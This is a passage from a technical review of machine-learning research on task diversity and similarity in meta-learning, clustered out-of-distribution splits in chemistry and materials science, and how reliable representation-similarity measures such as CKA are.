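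The comparison with training from scratch is better evidence. At large $N$, the networks trained on other tasks usually beat this baseline on SeisTask but lost to it on OOD-STEAD. Their earlier training was therefore less useful for the real earthquakes, unless those are also easier to learn from scratch.

CKA likely misses some of the difficulty of adaptation because it compares two finished networks, each trained on one task, whereas adaptation starts from a network trained on many tasks and changes its weights step by step. CKA also ignores rotations, so it can give a perfect score to two networks whose weights differ almost everywhere, even though fine-tuning one into the other could take many steps.

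The CKA score also covers only part of the network. Myren and colleagues computed it at the pooling layer, but fine-tuning also updates the classifier that follows, which contains more than half of the largest network's parameters. Two networks could therefore represent every recording identically at that layer and still differ in which recordings they classify as earthquakes.

Within SeisTask, CKA similarity had tracked cross-task accuracy, but that check tested networks without adapting them. It gave no reason to expect that similarity would also predict the number of fine-tuning steps, let alone on real recordings from another collection. An experimenter who needs to know how much fine-tuning new tasks require would learn more from even a short run on a few of them than from the CKA score.

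### Sampling tasks by their place in the tree

The 141 training tasks contain groups of similar tasks, so sampling them uniformly trains the model on some kinds of signal much more often than others. Myren and colleagues tried to even this out by weighting the tasks using a new dendrogram of the training tasks only. A task $k$ branchings below the root gets the weight $2^{-k}$, which is the probability of reaching it from the root by tossing a coin at every branching.

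Suppose a tree has four training tasks, A, B, C and D. The root separates A from the rest, the next branch separates B from C and D, and the last separates C from D. The table lists the tasks' weights and their invented similarities to two test sets.

| Task | Branchings | Weight | Similarity to test set 1 | Similarity to test set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 40 | 70 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 50 | 50 |
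| C | 3 | 1/8 | 70 | 40 |
| D | 3 | 1/8 | 70 | 40 |

Uniform sampling gives an average similarity of 57.5 to the first test set and 50 to the second. The tree weights reverse these averages, moving training away from the first test set and towards the second.

The experiment, which used Reptile and FOMAML, gave similar results. Accuracy fell on the SeisTask test tasks, where diverse sampling gave more weight to less similar training tasks, and rose on OOD-STEAD, where it gave more weight to more similar ones. Myren and colleagues conclude that alignment between training and test tasks matters more than diversity itself.

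The opposite results are evidence against the idea that diversity generally helps or hurts. The evidence that similarity caused them is much weaker, because there are only two test sets and two sampling rules. If accuracy were equally likely to go up or down in each case, both changes would match the direction of the change in similarity a quarter of the time by chance. All the weights also come from one clustering method, and Myren and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of managing diversity may give different results.

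Diverse sampling also guided the choice of validation tasks, which determine when training stops, and it concentrates training on fewer tasks. In the four-task example, two random draws pick the same task 34% of the time with the tree weights and 25% of the time with uniform ones. In the experiment, no task could appear twice in a batch of five, which limits this effect. A cleaner test would train on equal numbers of tasks from Train A and Train B, the subgroups farther from and nearer to the test tasks, and compare the results.

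For OOD-STEAD, CKA correctly indicated which sampling rule would help, although its overall level was misleading about how fast networks would adapt. It may therefore be more useful for ranking training tasks against a fixed test set than for comparing test sets.

### Repeating tasks and spreading them out

Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022) tested diversity on a larger scale, using image benchmarks. In *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, they compared eight ways of choosing training tasks, using six meta-learning methods and a common pool of 1,024 test tasks. The table shows some of their miniImageNet results, as percentage accuracy with one example per class. The two "spread-out" samplers favour tasks whose classes have very different embeddings. The static version takes these embeddings from a trained prototypical network, and the dynamic version from the model being trained.

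| Training tasks | Diversity score | MAML | Reptile | Prototypical networks | MetaOptNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, repeated | 0.00 | 36.70 | 32.38 | 37.83 | 36.62 |
| One batch of tasks, repeated | 0.00 | 48.78 | 40.80 | 47.32 | 53.50 |
| Uniform | 1.00 | 48.86 | 41.42 | 48.56 | 55.02 |
| Spread-out, dynamic | 12.40 | 48.99 | 40.40 | 46.73 | 48.26 |
| Spread-out, static | 12.86 | 48.14 | 40.19 | 47.22 | 52.74 |

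Repeating one task gave poor results, but repeating one batch lowered scores by at most 1.5 points in this table, and extra diversity brought no real gain. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a few repeated tasks are enough, and question whether meta-learners use additional data.

The diversity score, measured on Omniglot, makes the second row look more surprising than it is. The score is based on the volume that embeddings span. For example, two embeddings of length 1 span a squared area of 1 if they are at right angles and 0.25 if they are 30° apart. At the top level, the score compares whole batches, so repeating a batch always gives zero, however varied that batch is. On miniImageNet, the "no diversity" sampler repeated a batch of 32 five-class tasks, with fresh images each time. Drawn at random, those tasks would include about 59 of the 64 training classes, so the sampler left out hardly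 any.

Repeating a batch hurt accuracy more on less familiar images. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained on several image collections and tested on two new ones. Each batch had 16 tasks and so at most 80 classes. On traffic signs, repeating a batch lowered accuracy from 48.85% to 41.59% for Reptile and from 52.75% to 39.69% for CNAPs, a method that sets some of a network's parameters directly from the support set. Prototypical networks lost less than a point. MAML gained 1.6 points, but this means little because it scored only about 25%, and guessing gives 20%. A wide range of training tasks therefore helped some methods when the test was far from training.

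The one large gain reported for the spread-out samplers is probably a copying error. On Omniglot tasks with 20 classes, the dynamic version reportedly raised the accuracy of matching networks, another method that compares embeddings, from 74.62% to 85.36%. The second figure and its margin of error are identical to MAML's in the same row. *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* (2023) later extended the comparison to eleven samplers, including one that chooses tasks by their training loss.

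Myren and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues among the evidence that similarity to the test tasks may matter more than diversity. Kumar and colleagues didn't measure that similarity, but the explanation fits their results. Their test tasks combine classes at random, as uniform sampling does in training. Spread-out sampling picks classes that are unusually different from one another, which makes the training tasks less like the test tasks. Kumar and colleagues instead suggest that varied tasks force a limited model to learn several unrelated patterns at once. Testing the same networks on spread-out tasks would help to decide between the two explanations. If similarity is what matters, the networks trained with spread-out sampling should do best on those tasks.

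### Task2Vec and measured errors

Diversity can also mean the average distance between two tasks in a benchmark, which requires a distance that is cheap to compute. Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *TASK2VEC*, proposed one based on a single *probe network*, usually trained on ImageNet. For each task, they keep the probe's weights fixed and train only a new classifier on top. They then measure how much each weight matters for the task with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix,

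$$F_j = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_w(y \mid x)}{\partial w_j}\right)^2\right],$$

where $p_w(y \mid x)$ is the network's predicted probability of label $y$ for image $x$. If changing a weight would barely change the predictions, its entry is close to zero. Averaging the entries within each filter of the network gives a vector of the same length for every task, whatever its number of classes. The task embedding that Vu and colleagues used for text is very similar, but takes the correct labels where this formula draws labels from the network's own predictions.

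Images contribute most to a task's vector when the classifier is uncertain about them. In a classifier with two classes and a single weight, an image with input $x$ contributes $p(1-p)x^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the first class. The contribution is $0.25x^2$ at a probability of 50% and only $0.0475x^2$ at 95%. Harder tasks therefore tend to have longer vectors. *Supplementary material for TASK2VEC* shows that length also grows with the number of training images.

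To compare two tasks, Achille and colleagues divide each vector, entry by entry, by the sum of the two and take the cosine distance between the results. This distance is symmetric. For transfer from task $a$ to task $b$, they also define an asymmetric version,

$$d_{\text{asym}}(a \to b) = d_{\text{sym}}(a, b) - \alpha\, d_{\text{sym}}(a, t_0),$$

where $t_0$ is the embedding of a trivial task. The second term favours complex source tasks, and $\alpha$ was 0.15.

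They checked both distances against measured errors. In one test, they fine-tuned 50 copies of an ImageNet network, each on a different group of species, such as an order of birds or plants. They then trained a linear classifier on every copy for each of the 50 tasks to measure the error for every pair. For each task, they used each distance to predict the best copy, excluding the one trained on that task. A second test mixed animals and plants with clothing. The table shows how much higher the average error was than with the best choice.

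| Way of choosing the network | Species only | Species and clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +59.52% | +112.49% |
| Always the original ImageNet network | +30.18% | +75.73% |
| Symmetric distance | +42.54% | +40.30% |
| Asymmetric distance | +9.97% | +29.23% |

These are relative increases, so +42.54% would turn an error of 10% into about 14.3%. On species alone, choosing the most similar task by the symmetric distance was worse than always using ImageNet. Achille and colleagues explain that networks trained on very similar tasks may be too simple to transfer well. The asymmetric distance did much better, although they may have chosen $\alpha$ on the same tests, which would make its result slightly optimistic.

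Similarity clearly helped on one task in the error matrix, with albatrosses and related seabirds, where the network trained on a large collection of shorebirds and gulls had an error of 14% and the one trained on plants of the daisy order had 30%. But a network trained on a smaller collection from the same order of shorebirds had an error of 18%, while one trained on lizards and snakes had 15%. The size and variety of the source data can evidently matter more than how closely the species are related.

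Task2Vec also takes little compute. It recovered the 2D, 3D and semantic groups among 11 of the Taskonomy tasks in about five GPU hours, a tiny fraction of what Zamir and colleagues' transfers took.

### Benchmarks with a low diversity coefficient

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, define a benchmark's *diversity coefficient* as the average cosine distance between the Task2Vec embeddings of two random tasks. Across four probe networks, the coefficient ranged from 0.062 to 0.117 for miniImageNet and from 0.064 to 0.103 for CIFAR-FS. They call these values low because the distance can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

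It isn't clear what a high value would be for photographs, because they didn't measure a more varied image benchmark. Random tasks from the same classes should also resemble one another, and small tasks may look especially alike because Achille and colleagues' estimator pulls the embedding of any task with few images towards that of the trivial task. The tasks here had 100 images each. The group's earlier paper, *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (2021), had put miniImageNet's coefficient at zero.

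Miranda and colleagues then compared MAML with ordinary training, using the same network and training both to convergence. On miniImageNet with five examples per class, MAML scored 62.4% ± 1.64, and an ordinarily trained network with a new classifier scored 60.1% ± 1.37. They treat the two as equivalent because the intervals overlap. But if the two estimates are independent, the margin of error for their difference is about 2.1 points, slightly less than the measured 2.3. This suggests a small lead for MAML.

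They also made synthetic benchmarks in which each task is to tell which of several Gaussian distributions a point came from. As the diversity coefficient rose, ordinary training began to outperform MAML. The coefficient measures how much tasks within a benchmark differ from one another, not how far the test tasks are from the training tasks. The two can vary independently, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the seismic results, where meta-learning was most useful on the very different OOD-STEAD tasks. The synthetic benchmarks were made more diverse by moving the Gaussians farther from the origin, which may also have made them easier to tell apart.

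The disagreement about network size is harder to explain. In the seismic experiments, meta-learning's advantage shrank as networks grew, but Miranda and colleagues found no such trend when they varied the number of filters per layer from 4 to 32. One likely reason is that the ordinarily trained networks adapted differently. Miranda and colleagues froze the network and fitted a logistic regression to its representations. When they instead adapted it with MAML's five gradient steps, its accuracy fell from 60.1% to 25.1%, barely above chance. That network had to start from a borrowed classifier, so the drop would probably be smaller on SeisTask, where every task has the same two labels.

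Still, Myren and colleagues adapted their ordinarily trained networks only by gradient steps, the kind of adaptation that Reptile and FOMAML train a network for. Fitting a logistic regression to the frozen seismic networks' features would show how much of meta-learning's lead comes from better representations and how much from a better starting point for gradient steps. Miranda and colleagues' measurements suggest that networks can match in accuracy even when their representations differ. By linear CKA and three other measures, their MAML and ordinarily trained networks grew less similar with depth, except at the final classification layer, where they were more alike.

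## Whether clustered splits in chemistry and materials science are hard for models

Chemists and materials scientists routinely keep whole groups of similar molecules or materials out of training, so their fields have many more tests with distribution shift than meta-learning does. Most of these tests split the data for a single task, such as predicting which molecules block a certain protein, and the model gets no labelled examples from the held-out group. They correspond to running a model on another task without adapting it. FS-Mol, a benchmark of drug experiments, instead holds out whole tasks and lets the model adapt to each one.

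### Splits by scaffold and by fingerprint

Chemists often split molecules by scaffold, the core of rings and connecting chains that remains after removing the side groups. *Reliable OOD Virtual Screening with Extrapolatory Pseudo-Label Matching* (2024) puts all molecules with the same scaffold on the same side of the split, so the test molecules have cores that never occur in training. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) justified such splits on the grounds that drug projects apply models to molecules that nobody has made yet, and that training and test data share fewer scaffolds when split by date than when split at random. On data from the drug companies Amgen and Novartis, scores under a scaffold split were on average closer to those under a split by date than scores under a random split were.

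Other splits compare whole molecules using fingerprints. A fingerprint is a list of, say, 2,048 bits, each on if the molecule contains certain small arrangements of atoms. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of bits that are on in both, divided by the number that are on in at least one. If one molecule has 40 bits on, the other has 50, and they share 30, their similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. Their distance is one minus the similarity, which is also 0.5.

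Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, compared ten such splits with a random one. They trained 14 kinds of model, from random forests to graph neural networks (which pass information along a molecule's bonds), on eight datasets of about 5,000 to 13,000 molecules labelled active or inactive. They scored each model by ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

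The table shows how much lower the score was on the shifted test than on an in-distribution test of random molecules from the training side. The K-means split clusters the molecules by fingerprint and holds out a fifth of the clusters. The UMAP split first compresses each fingerprint to two numbers, using a method meant to keep neighbours together, and then applies agglomerative clustering. Lo-Hi deletes molecules until no test molecule has a similarity above 0.4 to any training molecule.

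| Split | Average drop over eight datasets | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Heaviest molecules held out | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| K-means | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Lightest molecules held out | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Lo-Hi | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| UMAP | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The scaffold split was barely harder than a random one. Fooladi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of molecules per scaffold, which averaged 1.93. If every molecule had its own scaffold, splitting by scaffold would be the same as splitting at random. Also, changing a single atom in a ring changes the scaffold, so two molecules that differ only by that atom can end up on opposite sides of the split. The median distance from a test molecule to its five nearest training molecules was 0.577 under the random split and 0.610 under the scaffold split, compared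 with 0.705 for UMAP and 0.714 for Lo-Hi.

The negative value for Lo-Hi comes from a dataset on CYP1A2, an enzyme that breaks down drugs. The average score was 0.70 on the in-distribution test and 0.77 on the shifted one. The two tests use different molecules, so the drop reflects both the shift and any difference in how hard the molecules are to predict, as in the image benchmarks.

The Tanimoto distances still ranked the eleven splits in nearly the same order as the measured drops in score, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for classical models and 0.90 for graph networks. A distance that compares molecules as graphs of atoms and bonds did worse, at 0.67 and 0.74. It rated the test set of the heaviest molecules as the most distant, although the score fell by only 0.05 on that split. Because these correlations pool the datasets, they don't show whether distance explains why the UMAP split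 lowered the score by 0.05 on one dataset and 0.19 on another.

### When a scaffold split is hard

The mild result for scaffold splits may not hold on other datasets. Fooladi and colleagues note that their datasets mostly concern proteins that bind many unrelated molecules, whereas drug companies often have long series of closely related ones. Holding out a scaffold in such data removes a whole series, which may be why the case for scaffold splits came from company data.

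Scaffold splits were also harder on some public datasets. In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), a fingerprint model's error was 38% higher with a scaffold split than with a random split on ESOL, a solubility dataset, and 83% higher on FreeSolv, a dataset on the energy of dissolving in water. It was only 4% higher on lipophilicity, a measure of how a molecule divides between octanol and water. A model that used only features of the molecules' three-dimensional shapes had larger errors throughout, but its error on FreeSolv rose by only 31%. *Benchmarking machine learning and molecular dynamics methods* cites a similar finding, that how molecules were represented affected the loss of accuracy more than the choice of model did.

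How hard a clustered split appears also depends on the metric. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) tested models that generate molecules as text. Their loss on held-out molecules was only about 2% higher with a scaffold split than with a random one. But when a model with 32 million parameters generated new molecules, their scaffold similarity to the held-out set was 0.314 with the random split and 0.028 with the scaffold split. Scaffold similarity is a harsh test here because a model that imitates its training data well will rarely generate scaffolds missing from that data.

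### Whether the best model stays the best

If models keep the same ranking under a distribution shift, an experimenter can choose between them using in-distribution data. To check whether they do, Fooladi and colleagues correlated models' in-distribution scores with their scores under shift. Depending on the type of model, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.94 under scaffold splits, 0.40 to 0.60 under K-means splits, and 0.16 to 0.26 under Lo-Hi splits. They conclude that choosing a model by its in-distribution score can work when the test molecules are close to the training data but becomes unreliable when they are distant.

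These correlations mostly show whether easy datasets stay easy. They are less useful for choosing a model than they seem, because they pool eight datasets of very different difficulty. Under the scaffold split, the average score fell from 0.67 to 0.64 on a dataset about mutations and from 0.87 to 0.84 on one about a heart channel. Differences of this size between datasets produce a high correlation even if the models' ranking changes within every dataset. When scores are averaged over all models, the eight dataset averages correlate at 0.99 under scaffold splits and 0.22 under Lo-Hi, close to the published figures.

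In-distribution scores help in choosing a model for a dataset only if they correlate with out-of-distribution scores within that dataset, and this correlation varied. Under a split that holds out the most distant clusters, it was positive on the mutation dataset, negligible for one drug-metabolising enzyme and negative for another. Noise could account for much of this variation, because the models' in-distribution scores were very close together. *Assessing the Generalizability of Machine Learning and Physics-Based Methods with DNA-Encoded Libraries* also found, in a contest on predicting which molecules bind to three proteins, that better in-distribution results did not always mean better results on unfamiliar molecules.

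### FS-Mol and the hardness of a held-out assay

*FS-Mol* (Stanley, Lanini and colleagues, 2021) turns published drug assays into few-shot tasks. An assay measures how strongly a set of compounds affects a protein. The benchmark usually labels a compound active if its effect is stronger than the assay's median, so most tasks have roughly equal numbers of active and inactive compounds. There are 4,938 training tasks, 40 validation tasks and 157 test tasks, with an average of 94 compounds each. No protein in a test task occurs in training.

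Within each test task, they divided the compounds into support and query sets at random. They considered a scaffold split harder but unrealistic, because chemists on a drug project mostly test variations of compounds they already have.

The task split separates proteins but not molecules. Of the 27,520 compounds in the test tasks, 11,788 (43%) also occur in the training or validation tasks. For these compounds, the shift is in $p(y \mid x)$, because the molecule is the same but the label describes its activity on a different protein.

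*Quantifying the Hardness of Bioactivity Prediction Tasks for Transfer Learning* (Fooladi, Hirte and Kirchmair, 2024) scores how hard each of the 157 test tasks should be by adding three parts, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The chemical part is the average distance from the test task to its ten nearest training tasks, based on their labelled molecules, with more weight on harder training tasks. The protein part is the average distance to the ten nearest training tasks in the representations of a protein language model. The internal part measures the test task's own difficulty as 1 minus the ROC-AUC of a random forest trained on 16 of its compounds.

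The chemical distance, like the earth mover's distance between image collections, is the cost of the cheapest way to match one task's molecules with another's. In the version with squared distances, matching a molecule $x$ with label $y$ to a molecule $x'$ with label $y'$ costs

$$\|x - x'\|^2 + W_2(\alpha_y, \alpha_{y'})^2,$$

where $\alpha_y$ is the distribution of the molecules in the first task that have label $y$, $\alpha_{y'}$ is its counterpart in the second task, and $W_2$ is the distance between the two distributions. The names of the labels never enter the formula. If two tasks have the same molecules but opposite labels, the active molecules of one match the inactive molecules of the other at no cost, and the distance is zero. This suits prototypical networks, for which swapped labels are no obstacle, but would badly mislead someone who wanted to run a classifier unchanged.

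They then compared the score with the performance of a prototypical network that adapted to each test task on 128 compounds.

| Part of the hardness score | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Chemical distance | −0.63 |
| Protein distance | −0.34 |
| Chemical and protein distance | −0.60 |
| All three parts | −0.72 |

Protein distance predicted performance much less well than chemical distance, and adding it to chemical distance didn't help. Of these measures, protein distance is the closest to the rule that separates FS-Mol's tasks. Across different representations of molecules and proteins, the correlation for the full score ranged from −0.54 to −0.75.

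The paper describes performance both as the prototypical network's own score and as its gain over a random forest, but the correlation probably uses the network's own score. The gain tends to be larger where the forest does badly, so adding the forest's error to the hardness score would probably have weakened a correlation with the gain, whereas the reported correlation strengthened from −0.60 to −0.72. If performance is the network's own score, this change shows that tasks that are hard for a random forest are also hard for a prototypical network, which has nothing to do with shift.

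Chemical distance, however, does seem to capture shift. Its correlation with the internal part was only 0.02, so the difficulty measured by the random forest can't explain the −0.63. The clustered image splits had no such control. The random forest is an imperfect control, though, because it scored only 0.58 on average when trained on 16 compounds and must be a noisy measure of difficulty.

The correlation for chemical distance also depended on the number of neighbours used. It was −0.64 with only the nearest training task, −0.57 with the nearest 50, and −0.26 with the nearest 1,000. As with the image classes, having a few similar tasks in training apparently matters more than the distance to the training set as a whole.

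The best evidence comes from changing the training tasks while keeping the test tasks fixed. For each test task, Fooladi, Hirte and Kirchmair trained one prototypical network on the 50 nearest training tasks and another on 50 random ones. The average ROC-AUC was 0.772 with the nearest tasks and 0.698 with the random ones, and the nearest tasks gave the higher score on 118 of the 157 test tasks. With 500 training tasks instead of 50, the averages were 0.794 and 0.750. As in the similar experiment on miniImageNet, test difficulty can't explain the gain, but choosing the training tasks requires labelled data from the test task.

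### Leaving out an element or a crystal type

For materials, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, built more than 700 tests from three databases. Each test leaves out all materials that contain a certain element, or any element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or all crystals with a certain symmetry. The models had to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The score is

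$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true energy, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average energy in the test set. A perfect model scores 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0.

On the Materials Project database, a graph network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out one element. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so in 68%. Tests that left out a crystal symmetry were even easier. ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for every left-out space group, the finest symmetry category, and above 0.98 for 88% of them. Li and colleagues point out that crystals with different symmetries can have almost the same structure, since a slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into another type.

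A threshold of 0.95 is lenient for a model as accurate as ALIGNN, which scored 0.996 on a random split. If the test energies are as spread out as in the random split, a fall from 0.996 to 0.95 multiplies the squared error by 12.5 and the typical error by about 3.5. A model that scores 0.95 still predicts well, but the shift has clearly affected it.

The main exceptions were hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, with negative $R^2$ for the first two. No property of the elements explained the whole pattern. Chlorine and sulphur, for example, also attract electrons strongly, yet ALIGNN scored above 0.96 on both. Li and colleagues analysed a second model trained to correct the errors and traced the failures more to the compounds' chemical composition than to their crystal structure.

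The same split could also be hard for one model and easy for another. LLM-Prop, a language model that reads descriptions of crystals, did well on random splits but was the worst model in most tests on an element missing from the training data. It treats each element's symbol as a separate word, whereas ALIGNN and the tree models receive properties such as the element's row, column and attraction for electrons. Those properties place a missing element between its neighbours in the periodic table.

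### Whether training data covers the test materials

To explain why most tests were easy, Li and colleagues checked whether the training data covered the regions of representation space where the test materials lay. They used UMAP to reduce each material's representation to two dimensions, then estimated the density of training points around each test point. They counted a test material as covered if this density was above 0.001. The check needs no labels for the test materials.

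With magnesium left out of training, 76% of the test materials were inside the region, and predictions were much worse for the other 24%. With oxygen left out, only 13% were inside. $R^2$ was above 0.9 for some of the materials inside and close to 0 for those outside. Of the materials with five or more elements, 92% were inside the region, and even simple tree models trained only on materials with fewer elements could predict them. This had seemed a demanding test, and earlier work had presented success on it as an emergent ability of large models.

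The check works better for groups of materials than for single ones. Average error fell as the density of training points rose, but errors for individual materials varied widely at the same density. The check also depends on a map that distorts distances and on the model's own representations. If the model wrongly places an unfamiliar compound among familiar ones, the check will count it as covered.

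More training data helped only where the training set covered the test materials well. For materials with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. With fluorine left out, going from 100 to 100,000 training materials made ALIGNN's already poor predictions worse. With hydrogen left out of the largest database, going from 10,000 to a million training materials raised the error fivefold, while the error on familiar materials kept falling. The predicted energies for hydrogen compounds became systematically too high. Longer training had a similar effect on XGBoost, whose error on fluorine compounds fell for about 20 rounds and then rose. Early stopping based on in-distribution validation data would have ended training far too late.

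### Two ways to mislabel a split

These results include two opposite errors, calling a split shifted when the model handles it easily and calling it mild when the model fails. If an $R^2$ above 0.95 counts as handling a test easily, leaving out one element led to the first error in 85% of the Materials Project tests for ALIGNN and 68% for XGBoost. A stricter standard, based on each model's in-distribution error, would lower both figures.

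Treating an easy split as out-of-distribution makes models look better at generalising than they are. In materials science, it also made larger training sets look like a general remedy, because researchers tested them on splits where more data helps. Underestimating a hard split is riskier for the model's users. Someone who had seen scaffold splits reduce performance by only 0.02 on average might expect the same on FreeSolv, where the error rose by 83%. Likewise, the real earthquakes in OOD-STEAD looked moderately similar to the simulated ones but took many more rounds to learn.

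A single rule can lead to both errors. DataSAIL, which Fooladi and colleagues also tested, minimises the total similarity between training and test molecules. It lowered the average score by 0.01 on the heart-channel dataset and by 0.17 on an HIV dataset. Readers could see this difference if papers reported the drop for each dataset and model instead of only naming the rule.

Of these studies, only the work on FS-Mol is about splitting tasks. The finding from the others that is most likely to apply to task splits is that a group's name is a poor indicator of how far the group is from the training data. The FS-Mol results are consistent with this, since protein distance predicted little and the nearest few training tasks predicted much more than the nearest thousand.

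The sizes of the drops are less likely to carry over to meta-learning, because a meta-learner can adapt using a support set. ALIGNN's predictions for oxygen compounds were systematically too high but had a correlation of 0.9 with the true energies. The best straight-line correction would therefore raise $R^2$ to about 0.81, and a few labelled oxygen compounds might be enough to estimate it. For hydrogen, the correlation was 0.7, so the best straight-line correction would raise $R^2$ to only about 0.49. ALIGNN fails on both elements without adaptation, but after adaptation the shift might be fairly mild for oxygen and still severe for hydrogen. Researchers could test this on the materials databases by treating each left-out element as a task and giving the model a small support set of its compounds.

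## Experiments on the reliability of representation similarity

In the molecular experiments, two distances ranked the same splits differently, so the choice of distance affected which splits looked hard. Representation similarity has the same problem, because CKA is one of many scores and they often disagree. Several research groups have therefore tested the scores. They changed networks in known ways, or collected networks with measured differences in behaviour, and checked whether the scores reflected these differences.

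### Moving one point or one class

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how linear CKA responds when only some points in a representation move. For example, suppose a network with two units places 100 recordings at four positions, with 25 each at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a classifier labels a recording an event if the first unit is positive. If a single point in a copy of this representation moves from (1, 1) to (10, 1), the classifier still gives every recording the same label, but CKA between the original and the copy falls from 1 to 0.70. If the point moves to (100, 1) instead, CKA falls to 0.04.

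CKA falls this far because it compares inner products, which grow with the square of the activations. The moved point's inner product with itself rises from 2 to about 10,000, so that one point outweighs the other 99.

More generally, let $S$ be the points that stay and $\rho$ their share of all points, and suppose the others all move the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, CKA approaches a limit, which simplifies to

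$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}},$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of $S$ in the original, centred representation and $\lambda_j$ is the variance along its $j$-th principal component. CKA ignores a shift of the whole representation, so moving one point is equivalent to moving the other 99 the opposite way. With $\rho = 1/100$, a squared length of 2 and two variances of 1, the limit is 0.014.

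The limit doesn't depend on the direction of the move, so it also applies to moves that make classification easier. Suppose a network has 100 uncorrelated units that are each 1 or −1, and only the first unit separates events from noise. Moving all the events farther from the noise widens the gap between the classes but lowers CKA to 0.10.

Davari and colleagues found the same effect in an image network trained on CIFAR-10. They shifted the points of one class without crossing the boundaries of a linear classifier, and CKA fell to nearly zero while the classifier stayed above 90% accuracy. Moving one of the 10,000 points also lowered CKA sharply, but only when the point moved a long distance. They then retrained the network to change the CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all the layers similar according to CKA, and to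 85.4% when they made the layers as different as possible.

High CKA can also mislead. In their comparison of a properly trained network, one trained on random labels and an untrained one, the early layers had high CKA scores. But the filters in those layers looked completely different, and readouts showed that they were not equally useful.

Most of these changes were deliberate, and networks trained with the same procedure may rarely differ in such ways. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit work based on CKA. But they also cite a case that arose without deliberate changes, in which a few dominant images made the late layers of large networks look alike. In a set of tasks, a few recordings with unusually large activations could similarly determine the scores. Recomputing CKA without the 1% of inputs with the largest activations would be an easy way to check for this.

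### Whether scores follow accuracy

A useful similarity score should change when a network's behaviour changes and stay nearly constant otherwise. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested CKA and two alternatives for both properties. The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining squared difference. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds matching directions in the two representations and averages their correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

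In one test, they deleted the principal components of a BERT representation, starting with the smallest, and trained a sentiment readout on the rest. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the full representation exceeded the usual distance between two networks with different random seeds. The readout's accuracy was 80% with all components, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Readout accuracy at that point |
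|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA responds so late to the deletion of low-variance components again because it depends on the squares of the variances. Suppose a representation has one component with a variance of 10 and 90 components with a variance of 0.1 each. Deleting the 90 small components removes 47% of the total variance, but CKA with the original is still $\sqrt{100/100.9}$, or 0.996. The Procrustes distance, which runs from 0 to 2 when both representations are scaled to length 1, rises to 0.55.

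PWCCA had the opposite weakness. It placed the seventh layer of one BERT network farther from the seventh layer of another, trained with a different random seed, than from any other layer in the first network. Changing the seed therefore affected the PWCCA distance more than a large difference in depth did. CKA separated the layers much better.

Ding and colleagues also correlated each distance with differences in accuracy. They used the most accurate representation in a collection as the reference and compared every other representation's distance from it with the gap in accuracy between the two. The table gives the rank correlations for language models.

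| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Readout for QNLI | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer | Readout for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Readout for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Shifted inference test | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Test with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
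| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Test with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

CKA did best when the layers differed and worst when components were missing. The fourth row is the most relevant to distribution shift. Its 100 networks have similar accuracy on ordinary inference questions but between 0% and nearly 60% on a set designed to defeat simple word-matching rules. All three distances partly predicted accuracy on that set, although they used only representations of ordinary questions. No measure predicted much in the last two rows. All the networks in the last three rows were trained on the same task, so the differences between them are small, and networks trained on different tasks may be easier to tell apart.

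### Six tests and 24 measures

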